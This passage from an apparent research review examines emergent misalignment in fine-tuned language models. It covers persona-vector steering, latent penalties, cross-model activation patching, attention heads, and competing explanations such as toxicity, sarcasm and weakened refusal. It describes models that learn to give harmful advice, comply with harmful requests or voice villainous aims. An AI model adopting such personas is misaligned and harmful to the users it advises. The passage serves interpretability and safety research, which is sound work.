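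Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that such capability tests miss important changes. They trained two Qwen models and one Llama model on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at a range of strengths. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed, but hallucination steering reduced compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama.

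Most of this change happened at strengths where the models still hallucinated in more than 96% of answers. The vector therefore affected refusal more than hallucination, perhaps because persona vectors partly overlap with refusal. This side effect mostly improved safety, because training on the hallucination data had made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, which varied by benchmark. In Llama, it raised compliance from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but lowered it on another benchmark.

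Steering only partly suppressed the traits themselves. Ordinary training had raised them to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy was still between 28% and 76%, and hallucination between 70% and 95%. Chen and Arditi may have got a better result because they used data that taught facts rather than hallucination itself, or because they steered at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at only one. The audit used single training runs and did not test emergent misalignment, but it is a reason to be careful with the results above, because a persona vector can reduce harmful behaviour by changing something other than the persona.

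### Why misalignment returned with longer training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the successful BLOCK-EM models for one pass through the data. When they trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. In the model they examined most closely, misalignment reached about 32% after two passes. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the original 20 latents had not become active again.

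They considered three explanations. The latents might have changed meaning as the model changed, so the penalty no longer acted on what it was meant to block. The layers above 20 might have learned to produce misalignment without relying on layer 20. Or the earlier layers might have learned to use other directions at layer 20 that the penalty did not cover.

There is limited evidence that the latents kept their meaning. The SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations well, but good reconstruction doesn't prove that each latent kept its role. There is stronger evidence that changes in the later layers don't explain the returning misalignment, because it also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers.

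Patching gave the clearest result. It replaced the misaligned model's whole layer-20 vector, at each token that model generated, with the one the original model computed for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. The later layers kept all their fine-tuned weights but produced no misalignment from the original model's activations. The cause must therefore lie at or before layer 20, although replacing the whole vector cannot show which directions are responsible. In a separate test that patched only the user's prompt, patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones.

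Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran a new search at layer 20 and found more latents that could steer the model. They scored each latent by how much misalignment it added to the original model plus how much it removed from the misaligned one. The new latents averaged 14 points, compared with 24 for the original ones. Penalising a combined set of 100 latents from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training.

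Training can produce the behaviour without the original 20 latents. It seems to use them first because that is easier, and to work another way if it runs for long enough. The broader persona account could still be right, because an SAE can split one character across many latents, and training may have reached the same character through latents that the penalty missed. A first check would be to read the texts that most activate the new latents.

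### Why subtracting the direction backfired

Drake and Eberstadt tried the opposite of preventative steering, subtracting the persona direction while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs, and by at least 23 percentage points in each run, although the subtraction might be expected to keep the model away from the persona. Subtracting random directions of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, all below the ordinary rate for the same run.

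The researchers attribute this to compensation, meaning that training changes the weights to make up for what the intervention removes. Suppose the model fits the bad advice best when later layers receive a component of 5 along the persona direction, and the original model produces 2. Ordinary training raises this to 5. If the researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights must produce 9 for later layers to receive 5. When the subtraction stops, later layers receive all 9. Preventative steering reverses the sign. If the researchers add 4 during training, the weights need to produce only 1.

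In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Aansh Samyani trained a model on maths answers in equal parts Spanish, French and German while subtracting a vector for Spanish. The finished model answered in Spanish far more often. His results for misalignment are mixed. Subtracting an "evil" vector raised misalignment in a model trained to cheat on tasks, but not in one trained on obviously false answers. Without steering, the misalignment rates were only 1.4% and 2.6%, measured on eight questions. In the second case, adding the vector to a finished model also did little to produce misalignment. These tests are therefore weak evidence about whether the medical result generalises.

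Compensation is evidence that the persona is involved. Training could compensate just as easily for a missing random direction, but an excess of a random direction wouldn't make the model misaligned. Compensation is weaker evidence that ordinary medical fine-tuning works through the persona, because training might restore any direction that the original model relied on, whatever the data. Subtracting the persona direction during training on good medical advice would test this. If the model also became misaligned then, the bad advice would not be what made training restore the persona.

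The result also contradicts a simple account in which fine-tuning pushes the model along the persona direction and an equal push the other way cancels the effect. The outcome depends on how all the weights change in response to the push, and those changes may not be confined to the persona direction. While the direction is suppressed, later layers could learn to produce harmful answers from other parts of the residual stream. When the subtraction stops, the model would have both the old route and the new one. Measuring the finished model's component along the direction would help to distinguish this from overshooting along the direction. If the component exceeded the ordinary medical model's by about the amount subtracted, overshooting could explain the extra misalignment. If it were about the same, the model must have learned another route.

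Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona direction during training can prevent misalignment from insecure code but may backfire with bad medical advice. However, they projected the direction out when training on code and subtracted it when training on medical advice. A model can learn to offset subtraction by producing more of the direction, but it can't offset projection, which removes however much it produces. BLOCK-EM's penalty also discourages this compensation, and it reduced misalignment from bad health advice. The difference may therefore come from the method rather than the data. Projecting the direction out during the same medical training would show whether it does.

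Compensation may also explain why pushing the model towards the persona direction during training did not make it broadly misaligned in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment. That push is preventative steering, so if the model compensates for it, misalignment should not increase once the steering stops. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training can use the direction, because it was a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model that insecure code barely misaligns anyway.

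## Swapping activations between the original and the fine-tuned model

When researchers steer a model or project a direction out, they choose the value the direction takes. In cross-model patching, they copy the value from the other model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied the whole activation vector at one layer. The reset described earlier gives the fine-tuned model the original's value along a single persona direction, which matches the definition of an indirect effect.

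### Patching in both directions

Both models process the same text. At each step, the researcher copies activations from one model, the donor, into the other, the recipient, which then generates the next token. Both models receive that token, so every activation in one model continues to have a counterpart in the other.

Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's at one location measures how much of the learned behaviour is lost without fine-tuning's changes there. The reverse swap measures how much of the behaviour those changes produce on their own. The two results can differ, for the same reason that adding and removing a mediator can give different indirect effects.

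Unlike steering, patching does not require choosing a strength. If fine-tuning raises the component along a persona direction by 6 units at one token and does not change it at the next, the patch changes it by 6 units at the first token and not at all at the second. Steering would add the same amount at both. The donor model produces each patched value for that text, although the combination of patched and unpatched activations may be one that neither model ever produces.

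### One coordinate against the whole state

Let h⁽¹⁾ be the residual stream of the fine-tuned model at some layer and token, h⁽⁰⁾ that of the original model, and d̂ a persona direction of length 1. The component along d̂ is the persona coordinate. Swapping only this coordinate gives the fine-tuned model

$$h' = h^{(1)} + \big[(h^{(0)} - h^{(1)})\cdot \hat d\,\big]\,\hat d$$

and swapping the whole state gives it h⁽⁰⁾. At every token, a whole-state swap produces a hybrid with the original model's layers up to that point and the fine-tuned model's layers above it. The most informative number is the ratio of the two effects:

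$$R = \frac{\text{change in misalignment from swapping the persona coordinate}}{\text{change in misalignment from swapping the whole state}}$$

Dividing the coordinate effect by the whole-state effect accounts for how much of the learned behaviour passes through each layer. A whole-state swap near the top of the network removes almost everything that fine-tuning did, while one near the bottom removes very little. Without this division, a weak coordinate effect could mean either that the persona direction matters little or that most of the behaviour arises in later layers.

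The misalignment rates in this example are invented.

| Swapped at layer 20 | Original activations into fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned activations into original model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 1% |
| Persona coordinate only | 17% | 3% |
| Everything except the persona coordinate | 8% | 6% |
| Whole state | 5% | 11% |

In the fine-tuned model, swapping in the original's whole state at layer 20 lowers the rate of misaligned answers by 16 percentage points, and swapping only the persona coordinate lowers it by 4, so R is 25%. In the original model, the reverse swaps raise the rate by 10 and 2 points, so R is 20%. The persona direction therefore mediates a small part of layer 20's effect, and most of the effect comes through other directions. The fine-tuned model still gives 5% misaligned answers with the original's whole state because fine-tuning also changed the layers above.

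A random direction is a weak control, as it is for projection. A better control is another direction along which the models differ as much as they do along the persona direction.

### Which tokens carry the learned behaviour

Most patching studies of fine-tuned models have swapped much more than one coordinate, to find where in the text or the network a behaviour depends on what fine-tuning changed. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the entire KV cache of earlier tokens, which stores the key and value that a transformer computes for each token at each layer. In a standard transformer, later tokens get information about earlier ones only from this cache.

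They used LoRA to fine-tune three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, and patched in both directions between the original and fine-tuned models. They varied how much of the cache came from the donor model: every prompt token except the last, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer. The tasks fell into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
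|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Always answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions | Misalignment from bad advice, sycophancy | Shows much of it | Mostly loses it |
| Capabilities | Extracting structured records, converting spelling to pronunciation | Mostly does not show it | Mostly keeps it |

After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. That is two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate, although the patch covered the answer tokens as well as the prompt.

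For the dispositions, the last token of the prompt had a large effect. This token belongs to the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's). In the Qwen models, patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the original at every prompt token except the last did not make the original misaligned. Patching the same tokens in the other direction removed misalignment from the fine-tuned model. The activations at those earlier tokens therefore matter, but only together with fine-tuning's other changes. A test that only added activations to the original model would have missed their effect.

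Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time and measured how closely the recipient's next-word probabilities matched each model's. The match shifted abruptly at template tokens and at a few tokens of the default system prompt, including those that spell "Qwen". These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA training may work like learned steering, which writes a behaviour into positions the model always sees and so triggers something the original model could already do.

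When patching the prompt alone transfers misalignment, the cause is in place before the model starts its answer. A persona latent that only responded to harmful words in the answer could not explain that. But the result does not point to a persona in particular, because the cache contains everything the model computed about the prompt, at every layer. Answering in German, which can be explained without a villainous persona, transferred at least as well as misalignment did.

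Such a patch can also reverse fine-tuned behaviour other than misalignment. Loos and Eberle report that Jiachen Zhao and colleagues had earlier restored alignment in misaligned models by patching in the original model's cache at all positions before the user's question. The same patch made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again. Fully fine-tuned models and those trained at higher learning rates seem to depend less on their cache, so the finding may not extend to models like the fully fine-tuned GPT-4o.

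#### Narrow and broad behaviours depend on different tokens

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect token positions to how far a behaviour spreads. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences its answers under every system prompt, and local personas that particular prompts trigger. The effects of training should spread widely if it changes the default persona, but stay limited to the relevant prompt if it changes a local one.

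One study trained 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under 15 system prompts. It defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread to other prompts, while some other training prompts kept it confined.

To find which tokens the behaviour depended on, Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's, one layer at a time, while the model processed the prompt. They patched either the system prompt and the start of the user's turn, or the tokens that open the assistant's turn. They tested only goblins and reward hacking, and found that narrow behaviours depended more on the system and user tokens, while broad ones depended more on the assistant tokens. The effects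 were largest in the middle layers.

This fits their hypothesis, but it would probably happen without personas too. The tokens that open the assistant's turn are the same under every system prompt, so a change that acts on them can affect answers under all prompts, while a change that acts on the words of one system prompt can affect answers only when those words are present. How broadly the new behaviour appears would then depend on where the change acts, regardless of whether it involved a character, a habit or a single word.

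The patch replaced the whole residual stream, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Zhao and colleagues use a "persona vector" elsewhere in the study, but it doesn't help here. It is the average activation under a system prompt, not the difference between answers with and without a trait, and they did not swap it between models.

### Which attention heads carry it

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads that misalignment depends on. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each model, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23 from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 questions.

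They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the top five in all three models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The behavioural test replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's own top five attention heads with the original model's outputs while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. The controls were ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

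| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads swapped | Random heads swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Each rate comes from 144 answers to only nine questions, so the exact sizes of the reductions are uncertain, but all three clearly exceed the random ones.

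The heads were chosen partly by using the misalignment direction, but the swap restored their entire output to its original values, not just the component along that direction. The heads could therefore turn the activations towards the misalignment direction but cause misalignment through another part of their output.

The direction may still matter. On ten other questions, copying the five heads into the original model reproduced about 22% of the shift towards the misalignment direction in the medical case, 48% in the financial case and 52% in the sports case. Swapping them out removed 41%, 75% and 73% of the misalignment, respectively. The medical percentages were the lowest on both measures, as expected if the direction carries part of the effect, but three models are too few to establish a relationship.

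Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. This restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference between fixed aligned and misaligned answers. The heads' outputs are therefore partly interchangeable across the three kinds of advice, which is consistent with the transfer from medical to sports advice found by Soligo and colleagues. The study did not include a model trained on insecure code, and transfer between such models and those trained on advice has mostly failed.

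#### A head may only pass the change on

A head with a large patching effect may not be where fine-tuning made the important change. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can matter because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. In the misalignment experiment, a head's output differs between the models partly because LoRA changed the head and partly because the head received different input.

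Their method swaps a component's weights instead of its activations. If putting the fine-tuned weights of one head into the original model recovers the behaviour, or an internal signal of it, then the learned change is at least partly in that head. For instruction following, they found likely sources of the signal in early layers and heads that gather and route it in middle layers. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir found are in layers 17 to 22 of 36, so they could well be routing a signal from earlier layers. Swapping only those heads' weights would test this.

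A component that only relays changes made elsewhere in the model can still mediate the fine-tuned behaviour, because a mediator only has to carry the effect. But finding such a component doesn't explain what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a persona direction read from its output may be a late result of those changes.

### Studies that isolate a coordinate

In their sycophancy test, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used both the coordinate swap and the whole-state swap, but they swapped activations between runs of one model under opposite instructions, not between an original and a fine-tuned model. They replaced activations on the answer's tokens at layer 20 and measured how much more probable a stored sycophantic answer was than a normal one under the model.

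| Replaced at layer 20 | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy coordinate | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| Whole state | 80.8% |

Dividing 29.7 by 80.8 gives an R of 37%. That is a very large share for one direction out of 3,584, but most of the effect still passes through the rest of the state. Swapping the whole state left about a fifth of the effect in place, probably because later layers could still read the instruction from the unpatched prompt.

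In the refusal test, restoring the coordinate recovered 94% of the loss and restoring the whole state recovered all of it, so R is 94%. This figure overstates the importance of the refusal direction, because the researchers had disabled connections chosen for their role in rebuilding that coordinate, which concentrated the damage along the direction they then restored. The sycophancy test doesn't have this bias, since the change of instruction could affect any part of the state.

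They also traced circuits, the sets of connections between components that carry out a task. Steering against sycophancy worked through a compact circuit, with 2,998 connections after layer 20 carrying almost the whole effect. The circuit by which the instruction itself changes the sycophancy coordinate was much broader, and even 200,000 connections reproduced only 83% of that change. The counts are not directly comparable because they come from different parts of the network, but they do show that a compact circuit from a steering vector to an answer is little evidence of how the behaviour normally arises.

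The single-adapter model of Soligo and colleagues gives a rough estimate of R for fine-tuning. Resetting the misalignment direction cut misalignment by 30%, and swapping the whole state at the adapter's layer would restore the original model exactly. If the original model gave almost no misaligned answers, R is about 30%.

In the model whose misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM, the 20 penalised latents had hardly moved in the harmful direction. Resetting them would have changed little, so their R must have been near zero, but swapping the whole state at layer 20 removed all the misalignment. This model is a special case, because the penalty had pushed training towards other routes to misalignment.

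| Study | What it swapped | Isolates a persona coordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Loos and Eberle | KV cache, both directions | No, locates tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | Residual stream at groups of prompt tokens | No, locates tokens and layers |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Outputs of five heads | No, locates heads |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Residual stream at layer 20 | No, locates a layer |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Coordinate, remainder and whole state | Yes, but between two instructions |
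| Soligo and colleagues | One direction of an adapter's output | Yes, in a model with one adapter |

None of these studies makes the comparison in an ordinary emergently misaligned model, with changes in many layers and a persona latent like #10. Existing techniques are enough to run this experiment. The studies that locate a behaviour suggest patching in the middle layers, with the tokens that open the assistant's turn patched separately from the answer.

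### When a swap opens a dormant pathway

Swapping a coordinate can produce an effect that the model's normal activity along that direction doesn't have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations by 4 units along a direction u that later layers ignore. A second direction w, at right angles to u, strongly affects the answer, but fine-tuning doesn't move the activations along it at all. The researcher tests a direction halfway between them:

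$$\hat d = \frac{u + w}{\sqrt 2}$$

The two models differ by 4/√2, or about 2.8 units, along d̂. Swapping this coordinate moves the state 2 units along u and 2 units along w. The difference along d̂ comes from u, and the swap itself creates the movement along w. That movement changes the answer, so the researcher wrongly concludes that d̂ mediates the behaviour.

Persona vectors could mix several changes in behaviour. For example, a prompt that asks for evil answers may change the model's tone, its plans and its willingness to refuse, so the evil vector may combine all three. If fine-tuning changes only the tone, swapping the coordinate along that vector will also alter the plans and the refusals.

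The whole-state swap provides a partial check. In the example, swapping everything except d̂ moves the state by −2 units along w, which cancels the shift from swapping d̂, so the whole-state swap has no effect. A coordinate effect larger than the whole-state effect is a warning sign. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where swapping one direction inside a layer had a strong effect and swapping the layer's full activation had almost none. The sycophancy result does not show this pattern, because the coordinate and the remainder each had a smaller effect than the whole state and both worked in the same direction. A milder version of the problem could still have inflated the 29.7%.

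In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. This is a good reason not to dismiss every direction that has an inactive part, but a check is still needed, because a claim about fine-tuning requires that fine-tuning itself moves the part of the direction that affects behaviour. A researcher can split the persona direction into the part along which the two models differ and the remainder, then swap activations along the first part only. If the effect disappears, the original result was probably an illusion.

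### When fine-tuning changes how later layers respond

A coordinate swap can also miss a persona direction that contributes to the behaviour. Suppose the persona coordinate is 2 in both models, but fine-tuning changed the later layers so that a 2 now leads to harmful advice. Swapping the coordinate would do nothing, because the values are equal, but projecting the direction out of the fine-tuned model would stop the harmful advice. The direction would be a cause of the behaviour, but it would not mediate the effect of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning left the coordinate unchanged.

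*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found changes of roughly this kind between base models and their chat-trained versions. In one test, models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. A simple classifier could read the right answer almost perfectly from every base model's internal activations, but several of these models answered badly.

Laubrock measured accuracy as d′, which is 0 at chance, negative when a model tends to rank false statements as truer than true ones, and about 4.5 when it makes no errors. In the model Apertus, d′ rose from −0.88 to the maximum after supervised fine-tuning. At layer 16, swapping the activations on the statement's words had no effect. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations on the tokens after the statement fully corrected its answers.

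In Apertus, fine-tuning therefore mostly changed how the model used a statement it already represented well. In OLMo 2, however, the fine-tuned activations on the statement's words alone transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12, so training had also changed the representation. The study concerns truth and authorship judgments, not personas, but it shows that fine-tuning can cause both kinds of change and that a swap at one layer may reveal only one of them.

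A researcher could set the coordinate along a persona direction to the same series of values in both models and plot the misalignment rate against it. A steeper curve in the fine-tuned model would mean that its later layers respond more strongly to the same persona. This would also explain why a value that fine-tuning reaches might cause little misalignment in the original model.

#### Hybrids with effects of their own

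Patched models combine parts of two networks that did not train together, and can behave unlike either. Laubrock asked models whether summaries of textbook chapters came from a person or an AI. The Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. A hybrid with its first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model scored −0.50, worse than both, while a hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, better than both. Six of the 18 Apertus hybrids had scores reliably outside the range between those of the base and fine-tuned models.

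On factual statements, where fine-tuning had little effect on the answers, none of the 14 Apertus hybrids did. This shows that mixing layers doesn't disrupt every judgment, but Laubrock notes that the control is imperfect. The models were good at the factual task but close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the answers.

Patching can also break a model. When Loos and Eberle patched the original model's cache into models trained to parse sentences, for both prompt and answer, 17 to 41% of the outputs collapsed into repetition. A fall in misalignment under these conditions would be weak evidence that the replaced activations had caused the misalignment.

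Emergent misalignment is near zero in the original model, so some hybrid effects are easy to spot, such as a misalignment rate above the fine-tuned model's own. Others could be mistaken for the effect of removing a persona. For example, a mismatch between layers could lower misalignment by making the recipient more cautious. To detect this, researchers could run the same swap with a model fine-tuned on good advice as the donor or the recipient. If swapping the persona coordinate also changed how often that model refused harmless requests, part of the effect would come from the mixing itself.

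## Persona or general toxicity, negativity and tone

Steering, ablation and patching change a model's activations along a direction, regardless of what that direction represents. Resetting latent #10 would have the same effect on GPT-4o whether the latent represented a villain, violent language or a bad mood. A direction could therefore mediate all of emergent misalignment without representing a character, so the persona account needs separate evidence about what the direction represents.

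### Six explanations

According to the persona account, a malicious character has several traits that go together, so a model that represents the character more strongly shows all of them, including traits that were absent from its training data. There are five simpler alternatives to this account.

| What fine-tuning changes | What would set this explanation apart |
|---|---|
| A harmful character becomes more active | The direction responds to a polite villain, and raising it changes several traits together |
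| Toxic content becomes more likely | The direction responds to violent or offensive text with no character in it, but not to calm bad advice |
| Sentiment becomes more negative | The direction responds to text that is gloomy but harmless |
| Tone becomes sarcastic | The direction responds to harmless sarcasm, and the bad advice reads as a joke |
| Refusal weakens | The model complies with harmful requests but still answers harmless questions well |
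| The model drifts back towards its state before chat training | Any training that causes as much drift causes as much misalignment |

Several of these could be true at once. A villain is usually toxic, often negative and never refuses to do harm, so most of the usual evidence fits more than one row.

### What latent #10 responds to

Wang and colleagues give five kinds of evidence that latent #10 represents a toxic persona, but four of them would fit a latent for toxic content about as well. The words it promotes are about killing and attacks and don't describe a kind of speaker. Its top pretraining passages mostly contain both a nasty speaker and nasty speech. One of its top examples from chat logs is a jailbreak that describes a career counsellor with no ethics, who is clearly a character, but another is a user's request to make a demeaning passage more offensive, which describes no character.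 The steered model's output sounds villainous, with a wish for "unlimited control over the lives of all people", but any first-person text about killing and domination would sound villainous.

The remaining evidence is that persona jailbreaks activate the latent more than other jailbreaks. But the judge that sorted the prompts counted only "transgressive" personas, and the comparison included no harmless characters. It therefore can't show whether the latent responds to playing a character or to breaking rules.

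The effect of #10 on the training loss is better evidence that #10 is not simply a latent for toxic content. Steering with #10 made the bad advice more probable in every domain, including the subtly wrong answers, which are calm and full of technical detail. A direction that only favoured violent words would probably have made these answers less probable, because raising the probability of violent words lowers the probability of the words in the answers. So #10 seems to favour advice that would hurt the reader, even when the language is polite. This is consistent with a malicious character, but also with a more abstract representation of harmful intent that isn't tied to any character.

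To find where their misalignment latents came from, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for those most closely connected with the latents. They found recurring narratives about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. The persona account predicts this, but stories about villains also contain a lot of cruelty, so the search can't show whether a latent represents a villainous character or cruelty in general.

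### The sarcasm latents

Toxicity alone doesn't explain the other latents that misalign GPT-4o. Six of the ten involve sarcasm, directly or loosely. One of the passages that most activate #89, the latent for sarcastic advice, is a mock yoga lesson with an instruction to land on your neck. The text is harmful if taken literally, but it isn't hateful or violent the way #10's passages are.

Negative sentiment doesn't describe all ten latents either. #269 is plainly negative, responding to scathing reviews and promoting words like "miserable", "pathetic" and "dreadful". But #249 responds to understatement and promotes "harmless", "casually" and "ordinary", and #573 promotes words including "joy" and "relish". A direction that makes things sound less serious than they are can apparently misalign a model too.

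Wang and colleagues call the three most clearly sarcastic latents "sarcastic persona" latents because, in chats, they activate most strongly on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. "Tone" seems an equally good name, judging by the examples for #31, which include requests for sarcastic articles about GPT-3 and SWOT analysis, a business planning method. These requests are for a style, which the model can supply without adopting a persona.

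Some of the misalignment that the sarcasm latents produce may be only a change in tone, with jokes graded as misaligned answers. The grading rubric partly prevents this by putting satirical or absurd answers in a separate category, which Wang and colleagues discard. But the rubric excludes harmful or evil answers from that category, even if the model seems to be joking, so an ironic recommendation to rob a bank can count as misaligned.

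Sarcasm probably doesn't drive emergent misalignment in general. In the advice domains, Wang and colleagues trained some models on obviously wrong answers, which are often cartoonish, and others on subtly wrong ones. The subtly wrong data led to fewer satirical answers but slightly more misalignment on average. Part of the difference in misalignment may come from the grading, which doesn't count satirical answers as misaligned. Still, models can become misaligned without becoming noticeably sarcastic.

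The decoder directions of the ten latents are more similar to each other than those of random latents, and the sarcasm latents are the most similar. The ten could share a representation of a family of insincere or malicious speakers, but a general representation of bad behaviour would produce the same similarity.

### Weakened refusal

Weakened refusal explains compliance with harmful requests much better than it explains the harmful suggestions that make emergent misalignment surprising. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse should help a user who asks how to rob a bank. But ordinary models already answer questions about how to make money, so the loss of refusal doesn't obviously explain why a model would suggest robbery in reply.

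Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning causes misalignment mainly by removing refusal, using a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment questions because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice caused about as much misalignment in this model as in the safety-trained one. Since the helpful-only model had little refusal to lose, losing refusal can't be the main cause.

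Under reinforcement learning, by contrast, helpful-only versions of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. The grader can reward a bad answer only if the model produces one, and a tendency to refuse may make such answers rarer. Refusal could therefore make harmful behaviour harder to reinforce, even if refusal is not what training changes.

Persona vectors may overlap with refusal. Tang and colleagues suggest this is why adding their hallucination vector during fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance more than it reduced hallucination. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on HarmBench fell from 91.2% to 6.3%, while hallucination fell only to 70%. The overlap isn't complete, because the same model's compliance on another benchmark, XSTest, levelled off at 37 to 43%.

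Another possible explanation is that adding the vector stopped the model from learning a side effect of fine-tuning, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data alone had weakened refusal. This could happen whether or not the vector overlaps with a refusal direction. The study also didn't test an "evil" vector. The result is a good reason to measure refusal whenever researchers intervene on a persona direction, but it is weak evidence that the misalignment directions are refusal directions.

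### Drift towards the base model

Chat training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Further fine-tuning might undo some of that training and make the model respond as the base model would have. Drake and Eberstadt call this erosion and link the idea to 2025 work by Jeremiah Giordani. They contrast it with amplification, in which fine-tuning strengthens a specific misaligned persona.

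They measured erosion along the direction from the base model to the chat model, and amplification along their persona direction. All four chat models they fine-tuned on code drifted back towards the base model by similar amounts, but only the one trained on insecure code with LoRA became noticeably misaligned. The two directions are almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 in the chat model and 0.06 in the base model. Moving towards the base model therefore involves almost no movement along the persona direction.

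The angle is the weaker part of this evidence, because two directions can be nearly at right angles and still have similar effects, as Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) show in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They took vectors for roles such as a skeptic and a judge, which other researchers had extracted without reference to sycophancy, and compared them with a vector built specifically for sycophancy. The absolute cosines were all below 0.17, yet steering with three critical roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B. The Qwen figure is less convincing because random vectors also reduced sycophancy there. Kelkar and colleagues warn that a low cosine doesn't show that two vectors work through separate mechanisms, since later layers may bring their effects together.

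The behavioural comparison doesn't have this problem. If drift back to the base model caused misalignment, the models that drifted equally far should have been about equally misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also fine-tuned the base model itself, which has no chat training to lose. After LoRA training on insecure code, 1.84% of its answers were misaligned, about 1.4 percentage points more than after training on secure code (the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero). The rate is low, but drift can't explain it.

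Drift may still contribute in other cases. The comparison covers only models trained on code, and training on bad advice causes far more misalignment than training on code does. Drift could also strengthen the effect without causing it, because a chat model that has lost part of its training might express a persona more readily.

### Whether more explicit harm causes more misalignment

If misalignment came from learning toxic content, training data with more explicit harm should cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt rated how explicit the harm was in four datasets and fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each. The misalignment rates are averages over the base and chat versions.

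| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers | Size of persona slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

Misalignment rises from code to medical advice and then falls as the harm becomes more explicit. The toxic-content explanation predicts the opposite order for the three advice datasets.

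The comparison uses only four datasets, with one training run each, and the datasets differ in more than explicitness. Insecure code has a different format from advice, and format affects misalignment. The same insecure code does misalign this model under LoRA. Wang and colleagues' subtly and obviously wrong datasets allow a cleaner comparison because each pair covers the same subject, and there too the less blatant version caused slightly more misalignment. Neither result supports a simple link between how harmful the data look and how far the harm spreads. A latent that rises during training could still represent toxicity, because a model can learn a toxic disposition from data that don't look toxic.

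The last column of the table shows how strongly each finished model's training loss changes as the model is steered along a persona direction. These slopes put the four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. But a model that has already become misaligned may rely on the direction more, so the slope could as easily be a result of misalignment as a predictor of it. The persona direction comes from comparing misaligned answers with aligned ones, so it also includes any toxicity or negativity that separates them.

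Training on a character directly is a more promising approach. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training on answers that show a character's disposition caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on incorrect advice. Prompts that matched that disposition, with no role-play keywords or explicit unsafe requests, also made the trained models easier to jailbreak. Such prompts would contain little to activate a direction for toxic wording. The training comparison is less decisive, because answers in the voice of a harmful character may also be more toxic or negative than incorrect advice.

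### Sentiment and social valence

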